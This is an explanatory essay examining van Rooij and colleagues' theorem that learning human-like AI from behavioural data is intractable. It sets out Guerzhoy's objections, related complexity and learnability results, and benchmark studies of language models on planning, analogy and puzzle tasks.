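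Valiant also noted in 1984 that cryptography limits such learning. A good cipher uses a short secret key to turn messages into what looks like random noise. Anyone with the key can compute the cipher quickly, so it is an efficient rule. If someone without the key could learn from examples to predict even one digit of a new encrypted message noticeably better than chance, the cipher would not be secure. So if secure ciphers of this kind exist, no efficient method can learn every efficient rule well enough to predict its output even slightly better than chance. This holds even if the method's hypothesis can be much longer than the rule.

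That assumption alone is enough to make AI-by-Learning, as van Rooij and colleagues define it, intractable. Guerzhoy likewise points out that computer scientists have long known that some easily computed functions are impossible to learn efficiently. Hirahara's result has the advantage of resting on a weaker assumption, since NP-hard problems might be intractable even if secure ciphers don't exist. But it applies only when the program has to be very short.

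Other early results depend on the form in which the learner must state its answer. The rule "red and round, or striped and large, or smooth and heavy" has three parts joined by "or". Pitt and Valiant proved in 1988 that learning such rules from examples is NP-hard if the answer must have the same form. But the rule can also be written as eight conditions joined by "and", where each condition takes one feature from each part, such as "red or striped or smooth".

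The rule is easy to learn in the second form, so the difficulty lies only in stating it in the required form. If objects have twenty yes-or-no features, there are 9,920 conditions that mention up to three of them. The learner starts with all of these conditions and crosses out every one that some known member of the category violates. The remaining conditions, joined by "and", classify new objects well once the learner has seen enough examples.

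Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest found something similar for neural networks in 1988. They studied a network with only three units. Two of them each multiply the inputs by adjustable weights and check whether the sum passes a threshold. The third combines their answers. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights makes this network classify a given set of examples correctly. Even a small, simple network can therefore be hard to train. They also gave an example where switching to a more powerful representation made training easier.

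Hirahara's result already allows the learner to output any program, so changing the form of the answer doesn't help. A learner can avoid the result only by using a program that is more than slightly longer, because Hirahara proved that the problem stays NP-hard even if the chance case also rules out programs somewhat larger than the perfect one.

It is a long-standing open question whether learning is still NP-hard when the hypothesis can be any efficient program, with no tight limit on its size. Hirahara describes earlier work showing that some standard kinds of reduction can't prove that it is, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets, 2026) derives NP-hardness results in this area from unproven assumptions about cryptography and about the length of logical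 proofs.

These results hold even when data is plentiful. Suppose a program of at most 1,000 binary digits always gives the right answer. After about 7,000 random examples, we can be 99% sure that every program within that size limit that fits all the examples will be right at least 90% of the time on new ones. The examples are therefore enough to identify a good program, but there are about 2 × 10^301 programs to choose from, and nobody knows a fast way to find a good one in general.

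Extra data can, however, sometimes reduce the computation that learning needs. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, study cases where a fast learner needs more examples than would be enough in principle, and show that such trade-offs can follow from NP-hardness. The hope that more human data will make learning easier is therefore reasonable in general, but the Ingenia theorem already allows the learner as many samples as it can process in polynomial time.

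### What the authors conclude

Van Rooij and colleagues draw conclusions about existing AI systems as well as about Ingenia. They argue that engineers must have produced any real system either with a tractable method or by cutting short one that would have taken too long, and that neither approach can have solved AI-by-Learning. They infer that existing systems don't capture human behaviour even approximately, and call them "decoys". On this view, a system that seems human-like is wrong in exponentially many situations, and anyone impressed by it hasn't tested it critically enough.

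They say this matches experience, since claims of human-likeness have often failed under more rigorous tests. They also cite a study which found that abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models were often products of the metric researchers chose. These findings fit the theorem, but they would be just as unsurprising if human behaviour were learnable and the systems of the time weren't very good yet.

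The paper claims that existing systems fail even Ingenia's low standard, which is to do slightly better than chance. This claim is also stronger than it may appear, because a system could fall well short of a human and still meet that standard, like the program that never takes an umbrella.

The paper also rejects the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. It argues that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed in practice must have a tractable procedure that is guaranteed to find what they are looking for. According to the theorem, nobody can have such a procedure for AI-by-Learning. The paper doesn't deny that a machine could think in principle, since its argument grants that cognition is computation, but it disputes the inference that human-level AI is therefore achievable soon.

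This is a fair reply to anyone who claims a mathematical guarantee. But most people who expect human-level AI are forecasting from past progress, and a forecast can be right without a guaranteed procedure. The paper also calls it "astronomically unlikely" that a system built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind. A worst-case theorem doesn't assign probabilities to particular outcomes, so that conclusion needs a further argument that the human case is among the hard ones.

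Van Rooij and colleagues argue that engineers can't avoid the problem by building a mind in parts, with separate systems for language, planning and analogy. If engineers could build and combine the parts quickly, they would have a fast way to build a mind, which the theorem rules out. So building at least one of the parts, or combining them, must be intractable.

That argument doesn't rule out the possibility that every part of cognition could be easy to learn and only the combination hard. The paper therefore adds a separate argument about the parts. According to the paper, language, reasoning, problem-solving, analogy and perception are each domain-general because they apply to an unlimited range of situations. Learning any one of them would then be the same kind of problem as learning the whole of cognition, and just as intractable. But the hard cases in the proof come from a particular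 mathematical structure, and an ability can apply to any subject without having that structure, as sorting does.

The Ingenia theorem is only indirectly relevant to the trade-off between generality and tractability. It concerns how long it takes to find a program from samples of behaviour, whereas the results on planning, analogy and categorisation concern how long it takes to compute a capacity once a theorist has described it. The theorem would hold even if a fast, fully general program for planning existed, and at most it rules out one way of finding such a program.

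The theorem would also limit human scientists who tried to work out the program of the mind from behaviour alone by an efficient procedure. Van Rooij and colleagues accept this consequence. They write that neither creating nor explaining minds can be automated, and that cognitive science has to progress slowly, by developing theories and checking what follows from them.

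## Does the theorem apply to human behaviour and real machine learning?

Guerzhoy's main criticism is that van Rooij and colleagues use D for two different things. When they introduce the AI-by-Learning problem, D is the distribution of what people do in different situations. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time, and a method must work for all of them, including those unrelated to human behaviour. A method could succeed on human data but fail on other distributions, and the proof would not rule it out.

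Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Guerzhoy points out that chess moves follow the rules of chess, and that the images people see have a characteristic structure. A learner can use facts like these to rule out many distributions in advance.

The criticism also applies to the claim that the theorem gives a reliable lower bound on how hard it is to build human-like AI. Van Rooij and colleagues base this claim on Ingenia's perfect data and low standard, which make her task easier than a real engineer's. But as Guerzhoy replies, it may also be harder, because her method has to work for every distribution. His paper first appeared in 2024, and a version followed in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem.

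### The same argument about photographs

Guerzhoy tests the argument on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout the proof, every step stays the same, because the proof assumes only that a computer can sample the distribution D efficiently. So if the theorem showed that human behaviour is intractable to learn, it would show the same about ImageNet. But neural networks have classified these photographs well since 2012.

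A defender could object that ImageNet contains a finite number of pictures of limited size, while the theorem is about what happens as inputs grow. Guerzhoy's other example avoids this problem because its pictures can be any size. The task is to learn from examples whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. This rule is easy to learn at every size. For instance, a method that considers only average brightness can put the boundary between the brightest picture labelled "dark" and the darkest one labelled "bright".

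The theorem implies that every efficient learner fails on some distribution. It doesn't imply that any single distribution defeats every efficient learner, or that human behaviour is such a distribution. Guerzhoy compares this to logical formulas. Deciding whether a formula can be true is NP-complete in general, but it is easy for formulas in which each condition mentions only two statements. To show that a particular formula is hard, we would have to examine that formula.

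### The best defence of the theorem

It isn't clear whether van Rooij and colleagues have published a reply, so the best available defence is in their original paper. Guerzhoy quotes its appendix as requiring a method that learns "regardless of the distribution", and he accepts that the proof can work if the problem is defined this way. The theorem is then correct about learning in general, and the dispute is only about what it implies for people.

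Defining the problem with a single distribution would also make learning human behaviour tractable by default, which is a good reason not to do so. Suppose D is only human behaviour and, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, some program produces it. Then one extremely fast "learning method" ignores the data and prints that program. Nobody knows what the program is, but in complexity theory a problem counts as tractable if a fast method exists, even if nobody has found it.

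So theorists need a range of distributions and must decide how wide it should be. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij and colleagues consider it important that they included only distributions a computer can sample efficiently. He answers that this restriction excludes too little, because a computer can just as easily sample pairs in which the "behaviour" is gibberish. A better range might be the behaviour of every possible human community, with any language and any customs. A learner couldn't have the answer for one community built in, but it could rely on whatever all of them have in common.

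To prove anything about such a range, theorists would first have to define "human-like" mathematically. They would have to make decisions that the theorem didn't require, such as whether a system that never makes a mistake in long multiplication still counts as human-like.

### How much can a learner assume?

A learner's inductive bias is its built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit the same data. Every learner needs one. In the umbrella example, three yes-or-no facts gave eight possible situations. A learner that has seen six of them has four ways to fill in the other two. If all four are equally likely, any guess about an unseen situation is right half the time. The No Free Lunch theorems generalise this by showing that, averaged over all possible rules, no learner does better than any other. A learner can do well only by favouring the kinds of rule that actually occur.

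The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a bias that suits photographs. They used the same small detectors everywhere in a picture, so a network that learned to recognise an edge in one corner could recognise it in the others. A detector that covers three by three pixels has nine adjustable weights. If the network had to learn separate weights for each position in a 224 by 224 picture, it would need more than 450,000.

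A learner with the wrong bias can fail on a problem that another method solves easily. In the lamp problem, for example, solving simultaneous equations quickly reveals a wiring that fits. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, making many small adjustments that each reduce the error a little. According to the forum post *The subset parity learning problem*, no learner of this kind can solve the lamp problem in polynomial time. This is because a guess with all but one of the connected switches right does no better than a random one, so the learner has no small improvements to follow.

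The proof accounts for inductive bias, since Ingenia may use any method with any bias. Guerzhoy acknowledges this, but argues that some methods may suit human behaviour even though none suits every distribution. He accepts that engineers may never find a good enough bias, but nobody has proved that they can't.

Neerlandistiek (2024), in a report on a talk by van Rooij, describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers do make such assumptions when they choose a type of network. However, the theorem also covers learners limited to neural networks, so for it not to apply, the type they choose must also suit the data.

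### Does human behaviour contain hard cases?

Van Rooij and colleagues mention that people can, in principle, compute any computable function with pen and paper. If so, human behaviour might include the hard cases from the proofs. For example, someone might encrypt messages by hand with a secret key, and no efficient learner could predict the result.

Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out every algorithm in their heads. When they use pen and paper, they write down intermediate steps, which can make learning much easier if the data include them. Imagine that a person knows which of a lamp's 100 switches are connected. She goes along the panel and says after each switch whether the number of connected switches that are up so far is odd or even. A switch that is up is connected if her answer changes and unconnected if it doesn't. Hearing her answers for ten random settings of the switches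 would give a learner a 91% chance of working out the whole wiring. A learner who saw only whether the lamp was on would need about a hundred settings and would have to solve a system of equations.

*Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) proves something similar in a more general setting. Examples of inputs and outputs aren't enough to learn every computable function, even with unlimited time, but observing the steps of the computation turns the task into a simpler learning problem. Even then, no example set of polynomial size is guaranteed to identify every function that is fast to compute.

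Guerzhoy adds that hiding the steps can make the problem uninteresting. Nobody can predict messages encrypted with a secret random key used only once, but this isn't a discovery about human minds. Most of the algorithms people carry out may also already be published as computer code. If that code is in the training data, a learner doesn't have to infer the algorithm from its results.

The low standard in the theorem makes this defence even harder. Suppose every situation has two possible responses, one of them acceptable, so chance is 50%. If people use a secret cipher in a tenth of situations, and the learner is right 50% of the time in those and 80% in the rest, it is right 77% of the time overall. Even if people used ciphers in nine tenths of situations, it would be right 53% of the time, which is still above chance. A few hard abilities therefore can't make AI-by-Learning hard for human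 behaviour. Almost all human behaviour would have to be unpredictable to every efficient learner.

Hard abilities would matter more under a higher standard, such as matching people at everything they can do. There is some evidence that networks struggle to learn exact procedures from examples. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) describes experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which networks learned to add or multiply but never fully succeeded with numbers longer than those they had trained on. In a related study, networks learned shortcuts that worked almost perfectly on familiar kinds of input and failed on others. But the theorem concerns new situations from the same distribution as the training data, so these networks would have passed its test easily.

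### How large may the program be?

AI-by-Learning includes a limit, K, on the size of the program. Van Rooij and colleagues interpret K as the memory Ingenia has available, and note that she can always buy more. Her ability to buy more matters more than they suggest, because the NP-hardness result behind their theorem applies only when the limit is tight.

Hirahara proved that it is NP-hard to tell whether a perfect program of size s exists or whether no program up to n^ε times that size does noticeably better than chance. Here n is the length of the input, and ε is 1/(log log n)^c for some unspecified constant c. If n is a million and the logarithms are to base 2, n^ε is about 25 if c is 1, but only about 2 if c is 2.

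Networks usually have far more memory than that. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 1.2 million binary digits. A network with 60 million parameters of 32 binary digits each takes 1.9 billion, about 1,600 times as many. In Hirahara's hard cases, an engineer with that much memory could solve the equations and store the full list of connected switches without looking for a shorter description.

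Extending the proof to much larger programs would be a major achievement. Hirahara shows that a proof with a factor of 1.01n instead of n^ε would imply that if NP contains any problems that are hard in the worst case, it also contains problems that are hard on typical inputs. Theorists have long tried to prove this without success. The results based on cryptography cover programs of any practical size, but their hard cases are ciphers.

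### What would the theorem predict about real systems?

If the theorem applied directly to people, no efficient learner could predict their behaviour even slightly better than chance once situations became complex. Ordinary conversation lets us check this. A conversation of 1,000 characters takes about 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 possible situations. If a reply has 20 characters, each a letter or a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible replies, nearly all of them gibberish. Even if a million replies were acceptable in each situation, a random reply would almost never be acceptable.

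A program that always replies "what do you mean" would beat chance by about one percentage point if a person might say that in one conversation out of a hundred. The standard allows a margin as small as 1/n, which is 0.0125 percentage points here, so the program passes easily without having learned anything. Conversation is therefore not one of the hard cases, at least by the theorem's standard. The same reasoning makes it hard to accept van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing AI systems fail this standard.

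They could propose a higher standard, and many systems might fail it. AI-by-Learning would still be intractable, since a higher standard only makes the problem harder. But they would again need a separate argument to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases.

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that learning may be feasible when situations are "trivially simple", but the theorem doesn't establish how complex situations must be before learning becomes infeasible. Their statement that AI systems are wrong in exponentially many situations can also be true of a system that is wrong in only a tiny fraction of them. A system that gave an unacceptable reply in one of every million possible conversations would still be wrong in more than 2^7980 conversations.

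### The objection from evolution

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they propose.

| Kind of limit | What the sceptic claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | No computer can produce human-level language | Arguments from Gödel's theorems |
| Complexity | A computer could, but it would take too long | Fodor's frame problem |
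| Learnability | A fast program exists, but a model can't learn it from a feasible amount of data | The Ingenia theorem |
| Representation | This type of model can't express such a program | Comparisons with simple models of word sequences |
| Category error | Producing language isn't computation at all | The claim that text alone can't teach meaning |

Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of arguments are about learnability. The Ingenia theorem fits that category only loosely, because it limits computing time even when data are plentiful. He credits van Rooij and colleagues with stating their claim precisely enough for others to find the gap in it.

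Arguments about complexity and learnability usually depend on unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP. Guerzhoy argues that this assumption is hard to reconcile with the view that human minds are purely physical. Physical processes on Earth produced human minds. If producing them is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident. He thinks it is more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to accept such an accident.

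Evolution produced one kind of human mind in one series of environments, and P ≠ NP doesn't rule out success in a single case. So evolution gives us a reason to doubt that producing human minds is one of the hard cases, but little reason to doubt P ≠ NP itself.

Evolution is weaker evidence about what engineers can do, because it had no target. Any animal that survived and reproduced was a success, whereas Ingenia has to match a mind that already exists. Evolution also had billions of years and the resources of a whole planet.

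Children are a closer comparison, because a child learns the language and customs of her community within a few years, largely from samples of how people there behave. This shows that at least one learner can succeed with human behaviour. Defenders of the theorem can reply that she starts with a human brain, which evolution has already largely adapted to the task. That is a good reply, but it means that engineers need to find a suitable starting point, and the theorem doesn't show how hard that is.

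### Learning from rewards, search and running programs

Besides training systems on examples of what people do, engineers now reward them for correct answers, let them search through possible solutions, and let them write and run programs. The theorem covers more of this than we might expect, because Ingenia can use any method. She can give a program a situation from her samples and reward it if its response matches what the person did. The final program can search or run code, as long as it stays within the size limit.

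The formal problem leaves out information that the samples don't contain. A learner who can operate the lamp can flip the 100 switches one at a time and note which ones turn the lamp on or off, instead of waiting for random settings. A proof about learners who only receive random samples therefore doesn't automatically apply to learners who can choose what to test. Choosing doesn't always help, though, since a good cipher stays unpredictable even if an attacker chooses the messages.

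Rewards can also change the goal of training. A program that checks mathematical proofs can be used to reward a system for valid proofs without any record of how people write them. The system then learns to write correct proofs rather than human-like ones. Van Rooij and colleagues write about "human-like or -level" AI as if the theorem covered both, but the formal problem counts a behaviour as acceptable only if a human might show it. A chess program would fail that test if it always found better moves than any person could. The theorem therefore doesn't limit systems built only to solve problems well, although the hardness results about planning and other capacities still apply to the problems themselves.

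### What a proof about people would need

If NP-hard problems have no efficient randomised solution, no efficient method can learn from every distribution that a computer can sample. This refutes any claim to have a universal learning method. Neither side has proved anything comparable about human behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable.

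He thinks someone could conceivably translate a known hard problem into one about human behaviour, though this would fail if human behaviour is easy to learn. The translation would have to produce situations and responses that could occur among people. It would also need a realistic limit on program size, and a standard high enough that a stock reply doesn't meet it.

A theorist could start with one capacity that psychologists have already modelled precisely. For example, structure-mapping theory defines which analogies people should prefer. Different communities might describe the same things with different relations, and the theorist could ask how hard it is to learn a community's preferences from examples of analogies its members accept. The answer would be about people, though only as good as the theory of analogy behind it.

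## What have trained systems achieved on planning, analogy and categorisation?

Nobody has proved that human abilities are hard to learn, so we can look at how trained systems perform on tasks that require them. Most of the evidence comes from large language models. A score alone is weak evidence about tractability, because an exponential-time method can solve every small problem and a fast method can make errors on large ones. It is more useful to know how accuracy and the amount of computation change as the problems grow.

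### What a language model can compute

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each pass through the network adds one token to the end. Every pass goes through the same number of layers, however long the text is, and this limits what a single pass can compute.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe this limit using complexity classes. In one pass, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, a small class inside P. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of units can solve, if each unit can count how many of its inputs are on. Theorists believe that checking whether a map of one-way streets has a route between two places is outside this class. Planning amounts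 to that problem even when every state is listed in advance, so a transformer that has to answer immediately probably can't solve it in general.

Language models can compute more if they write out intermediate steps before answering, because each token they write becomes part of the input to the model's next pass.

| Reasoning steps for an input of size n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
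| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need about log n memory |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check, and possibly more |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The last row has an upper limit because an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer. Each token can draw on all the earlier ones, so simulating n input tokens and t reasoning tokens takes roughly n² + t² steps, which is polynomial in n if t is. A transformer that writes polynomially many reasoning tokens therefore can't solve every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly unless P = NP. Letting it run programs doesn't change this if the programs also finish in polynomial time. But it may still do well on the instances people encounter.

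The result that transformers can solve every problem in P is less practical than it sounds. It assumes a slightly idealised transformer, and it shows that suitable settings of the network exist but not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes probably takes too much computation to be practical.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) measured how many reasoning tokens two models use on simple problems of increasing size, such as deciding which of two symbols is more common in a list. With reasoning off or at its minimum, both models' accuracy soon fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was almost always right, and its token use grew in proportion to problem size. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on a list of 101 symbols, and its accuracy on longer lists fell to about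 75%.

In principle, a network could determine in a single pass which symbol is more common, because counting is what the units in a TC⁰ circuit do. So Merrill and Sabharwal's limit doesn't explain why the models needed reasoning for this. They may not have learned to do it in a single pass.

### From five blocks to hundreds

For several years, researchers tested planning in language models with PlanBench, a set of problems that includes the blocks world. According to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the best ordinary language model at the time, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.5% of the standard blocks problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, solved 97.8% of them. When the researchers disguised the same problems by renaming the actions and conditions, o1 solved 52.8%, while earlier models had solved only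 a few percent.

These problems had only three to five blocks, so the scores don't measure how a model's method scales. The first of the two studies also included longer problems and problems with no solution, and concluded that o1's gains were not robust.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much larger problems. They created 360 new tasks from eight domains of an international planning competition, with up to 477 blocks in the blocks world. Each model had one attempt at each task and no tools, and any valid plan counted. They gave the same tasks to LAMA, a standard planning program, and to recent competition winners, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. The table shows how many of the 45 tasks in each domain LAMA, the strongest winner and two language models solved. The last column gives results for tasks in which random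 strings replace all the names.

| Domain | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu (winner) | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 28 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Making and serving sandwiches | 18 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Painting floor tiles | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Running a lift | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Coordinating planetary rovers | 34 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
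| Pushing boxes (Sokoban) | 21 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Collecting and using spanners | 15 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Delivering packages | 33 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total (of 360) | 204 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of these tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Disguising the tasks by renaming reduced GPT-5's total to 152. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised the blocks world, Sokoban and two other domains from their structure alone, so it may have remembered similar tasks from training. But it lost only seven tasks in the four domains it never recognised, so memory of familiar domains can't explain most of its success.

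However, the totals are a poor guide to tractability, because a task that LAMA fails isn't necessarily hard. LAMA solved only 28 of the blocks tasks, although Slaney and Thiébaux's specialised program handles ten thousand blocks in a second. Gemini often used the easy method of first putting every block on the table. This method uses the structure of the whole situation to avoid search, but it doesn't show that Gemini can plan efficiently where no such structure exists.

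The models also failed on some tasks that require no search. A lift can always carry its passengers one at a time, so finding a valid plan is easy. But with up to 470 passengers, the plan can run to well over a thousand steps, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 9 of the 45 lift tasks. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for one task. In Sokoban, deciding whether a puzzle has a solution is PSPACE-complete. Each model solved a third of the Sokoban tasks, fewer than the planning programs did.

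The language models also used far more computing power. They needed large clusters of specialised chips, while the planning programs ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

### The puzzle dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size, including the Towers of Hanoi, and found that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. The models also wrote fewer reasoning tokens once a puzzle was too large for them. Giving them the algorithm didn't help, so the paper concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding solutions.

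*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replies that the study confused the length of a solution with its difficulty. The shortest solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves. At ten tokens a move, the full list would take about 330,000 tokens, five times Gemini 3.1 Pro's limit. When the critics asked for a program that prints the moves, several of the same models answered with high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models had the right algorithm, although they may have memorised it, since it appears in many textbooks.

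*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also points out that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people have to cross a river under certain rules, were impossible to solve. Apple's researchers replied that the models' performance on this puzzle collapsed early. That is a reasonable defence of their general finding, but failures on impossible puzzles still aren't evidence about reasoning.

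In terms of complexity theory, the Towers of Hanoi is an odd test of planning, because a simple rule determines every move. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary. The last 1 is in the third position from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. The number of moves grows exponentially with the number of disks, but choosing each one takes hardly any work. The puzzle therefore tests whether a system can follow a long procedure without making a mistake.

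Even rare errors make a long solution likely to fail. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 36% chance of completing the 1,023 moves for ten disks and almost no chance of completing the 32,767 for fifteen. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models the binary rule and asked for the first part of the ten-disk solution, with the disks' labels shuffled so that they couldn't use a memorised answer. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of requested moves increased.

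Independent slips may not fully explain the collapse, though. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let a model make one move at a time and see the resulting position, so it never had to write out a long list of moves. This did not delay the collapse. As the puzzles grew, the model's choices differed more and more from both the best moves and random ones. This suggests the model was consistently following a wrong pattern, which a limit on output length can't explain.

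### How effort grows with the problem

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues measured both the quality of plans and the effort spent on them. They asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to build one tower from blocks buried in separate towers. In their version of the task, moving a block usually takes two actions, picking it up and putting it down. The shortest plan puts every covering block on the table and then stacks the wanted blocks. If three wanted blocks have 5, 2 and 7 blocks on top of them, clearing them takes 2 × 14 = 28 actions. The new tower's bottom block is already on the table, so stacking the other two takes 4 more.

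In successful attempts, Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens for each action in the shortest plan, or about 1,500 tokens for this example. It found the shortest plan for some problems with more than 100 wanted blocks, while the planning programs had difficulty at about 25. Beyond a certain size, Gemini began to fail completely on some problems, which tended to be those where it had used the most tokens.

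A fixed token limit can cause such a sudden failure even if the work isn't growing exponentially. If Gemini 3.1 Pro also used 47 tokens per action, it would reach its limit of 65,536 tokens at about 1,400 actions, even though its effort was growing only in proportion to the plan's length. To tell exponential growth from a fixed limit, researchers have to measure effort on problems below the limit, as Bohnet and colleagues did.

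These problems don't require an exponential search, although the paper describes the model as avoiding one. Each wanted block is in its own tower, so a planner can clear the towers independently, and a short formula gives the length of the shortest plan. The results are also less uniform than the paper's general claims suggest. It states that Gemini's successful plans stay on the optimal line, but reports that Gemini solved about 58% of the problems in one standard set and only 21% optimally.

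With two wanted blocks in each tower, the model's success rate stayed about the same, but it found an optimal plan for only 10% of the problems. Valid plans were 25% to 35% longer than necessary. A formula still gives the length of the shortest plan in this version, so the plans became worse before the problems became hard in the mathematical sense.

Other models fail on much smaller problems. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved at most 20% of 30-block problems described in English. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved many larger problems in Corrêa and colleagues' tests, so the problem size at which accuracy collapses depends on the model and on how researchers present the problem.

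Gemini 3 Flash did far better when it only had to translate the English into a formal planning language for a planning program to solve. Its translations were correct for every problem of up to 100 blocks. The planning program ran out of time on the larger problems, so Jiang and colleagues checked the translations directly and counted each correct one as a solved problem. The perfect score therefore shows that the model can describe large problems, but solving them still takes a long time.

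A problem can be hard for a language model for reasons unrelated to its complexity. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually replaced the names of conditions in blocks problems that needed at most 12 actions, leaving each problem's possible states and shortest plans unchanged. A language model's success rate fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with all of them replaced, mostly because it proposed more actions that were badly written or impossible at that point.

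Problems that are hard for standard solving programs aren't necessarily harder for language models. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) tested whether models could tell if logical formulas could be true, using two families of formulas that look similar but differ greatly in how hard they are for those programs. The models' accuracy on the two families differed by only 1.7 percentage points overall, which could easily be chance, and some models did better on the harder family. The models could have a method that avoids the solvers' difficulties, but they may also have relied on clues unrelated to the search for a solution. On random formulas that can't be true, all 28 attempts in which a model didn't abstain reached the 16,384-token limit, so we don't know how much longer a full answer would have taken.

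More reasoning doesn't always help. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2 used the most tokens on a range of puzzles but did no better than GPT-5, which used the fewest. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 51.4% of the puzzles of normal difficulty for humans, but its accuracy collapsed on the hard ones even though it used more tokens on them. Most of the hardest puzzles were not solved by any model in the study.

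Newer models are more reliable. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026) tested seven models on finding the shortest solutions to sliding puzzles without tools. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100% for both execution and coordination, but their plans were on average 8.3, 9.7 and 13.0 moves longer than the shortest solutions, respectively. Even the best systems can therefore find a plan without finding the shortest one, as people can when drawing tours.

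The blocks world would allow a more direct test of tractability. Researchers could increase the number of interlocking deadlocks, which make finding the shortest plan NP-hard, while keeping the number of blocks and the length of the shortest plan roughly constant. If accuracy then fell or token use rose steeply, the cause would be the choices the model had to make, because the plan itself would be about as long as before.

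### Altered analogies

Much of the debate about analogy has been about short strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Most people answer ijl, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models did well on problems like this and concluded that a general ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training.

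Critics suspected that the models had learned from similar problems in their training text. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell therefore tested them with shuffled alphabets. In an alphabet that begins x, l, k, w, for example, the letter after k is w. The models did noticeably worse with these alphabets than with the ordinary one.

Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the models were bad at counting, and so struggled to find a letter's position in an unfamiliar alphabet. GPT-4 did as badly on the shuffled-alphabet problems as the critics had reported, but solved them about as well as people did when it could run code to count.

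Lewis and Mitchell object in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) that counting positions misses the point of these puzzles, whose inventors wanted to study general mechanisms of analogy rather than skills specific to letters. They also cite a study in which people were substantially more accurate than every language model tested, especially on analogies between distant subjects.

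GPT-4's success with code is good evidence that counting caused many of its errors on the shuffled alphabets. But a person can find the next letter in an unfamiliar alphabet by looking at it, and a general ability to find analogies should still work after a change this small. The results are also old, and later models may not share GPT-4's weaknesses.

Neither side's results provide much evidence about tractability. Two strings of three letters have only six complete pairings, so any method of finding the best mapping is fast. The complexity results for structure mapping depend on the number of objects and how often each relation repeats, and these tests don't systematically increase either. A language model that solved every letter puzzle could still do poorly at comparing two wars with ten countries each.

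### New puzzles and unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI tests require solvers to work out rules they haven't seen before. In ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that changes the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Finding what the pairs have in common is close to finding an analogy. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

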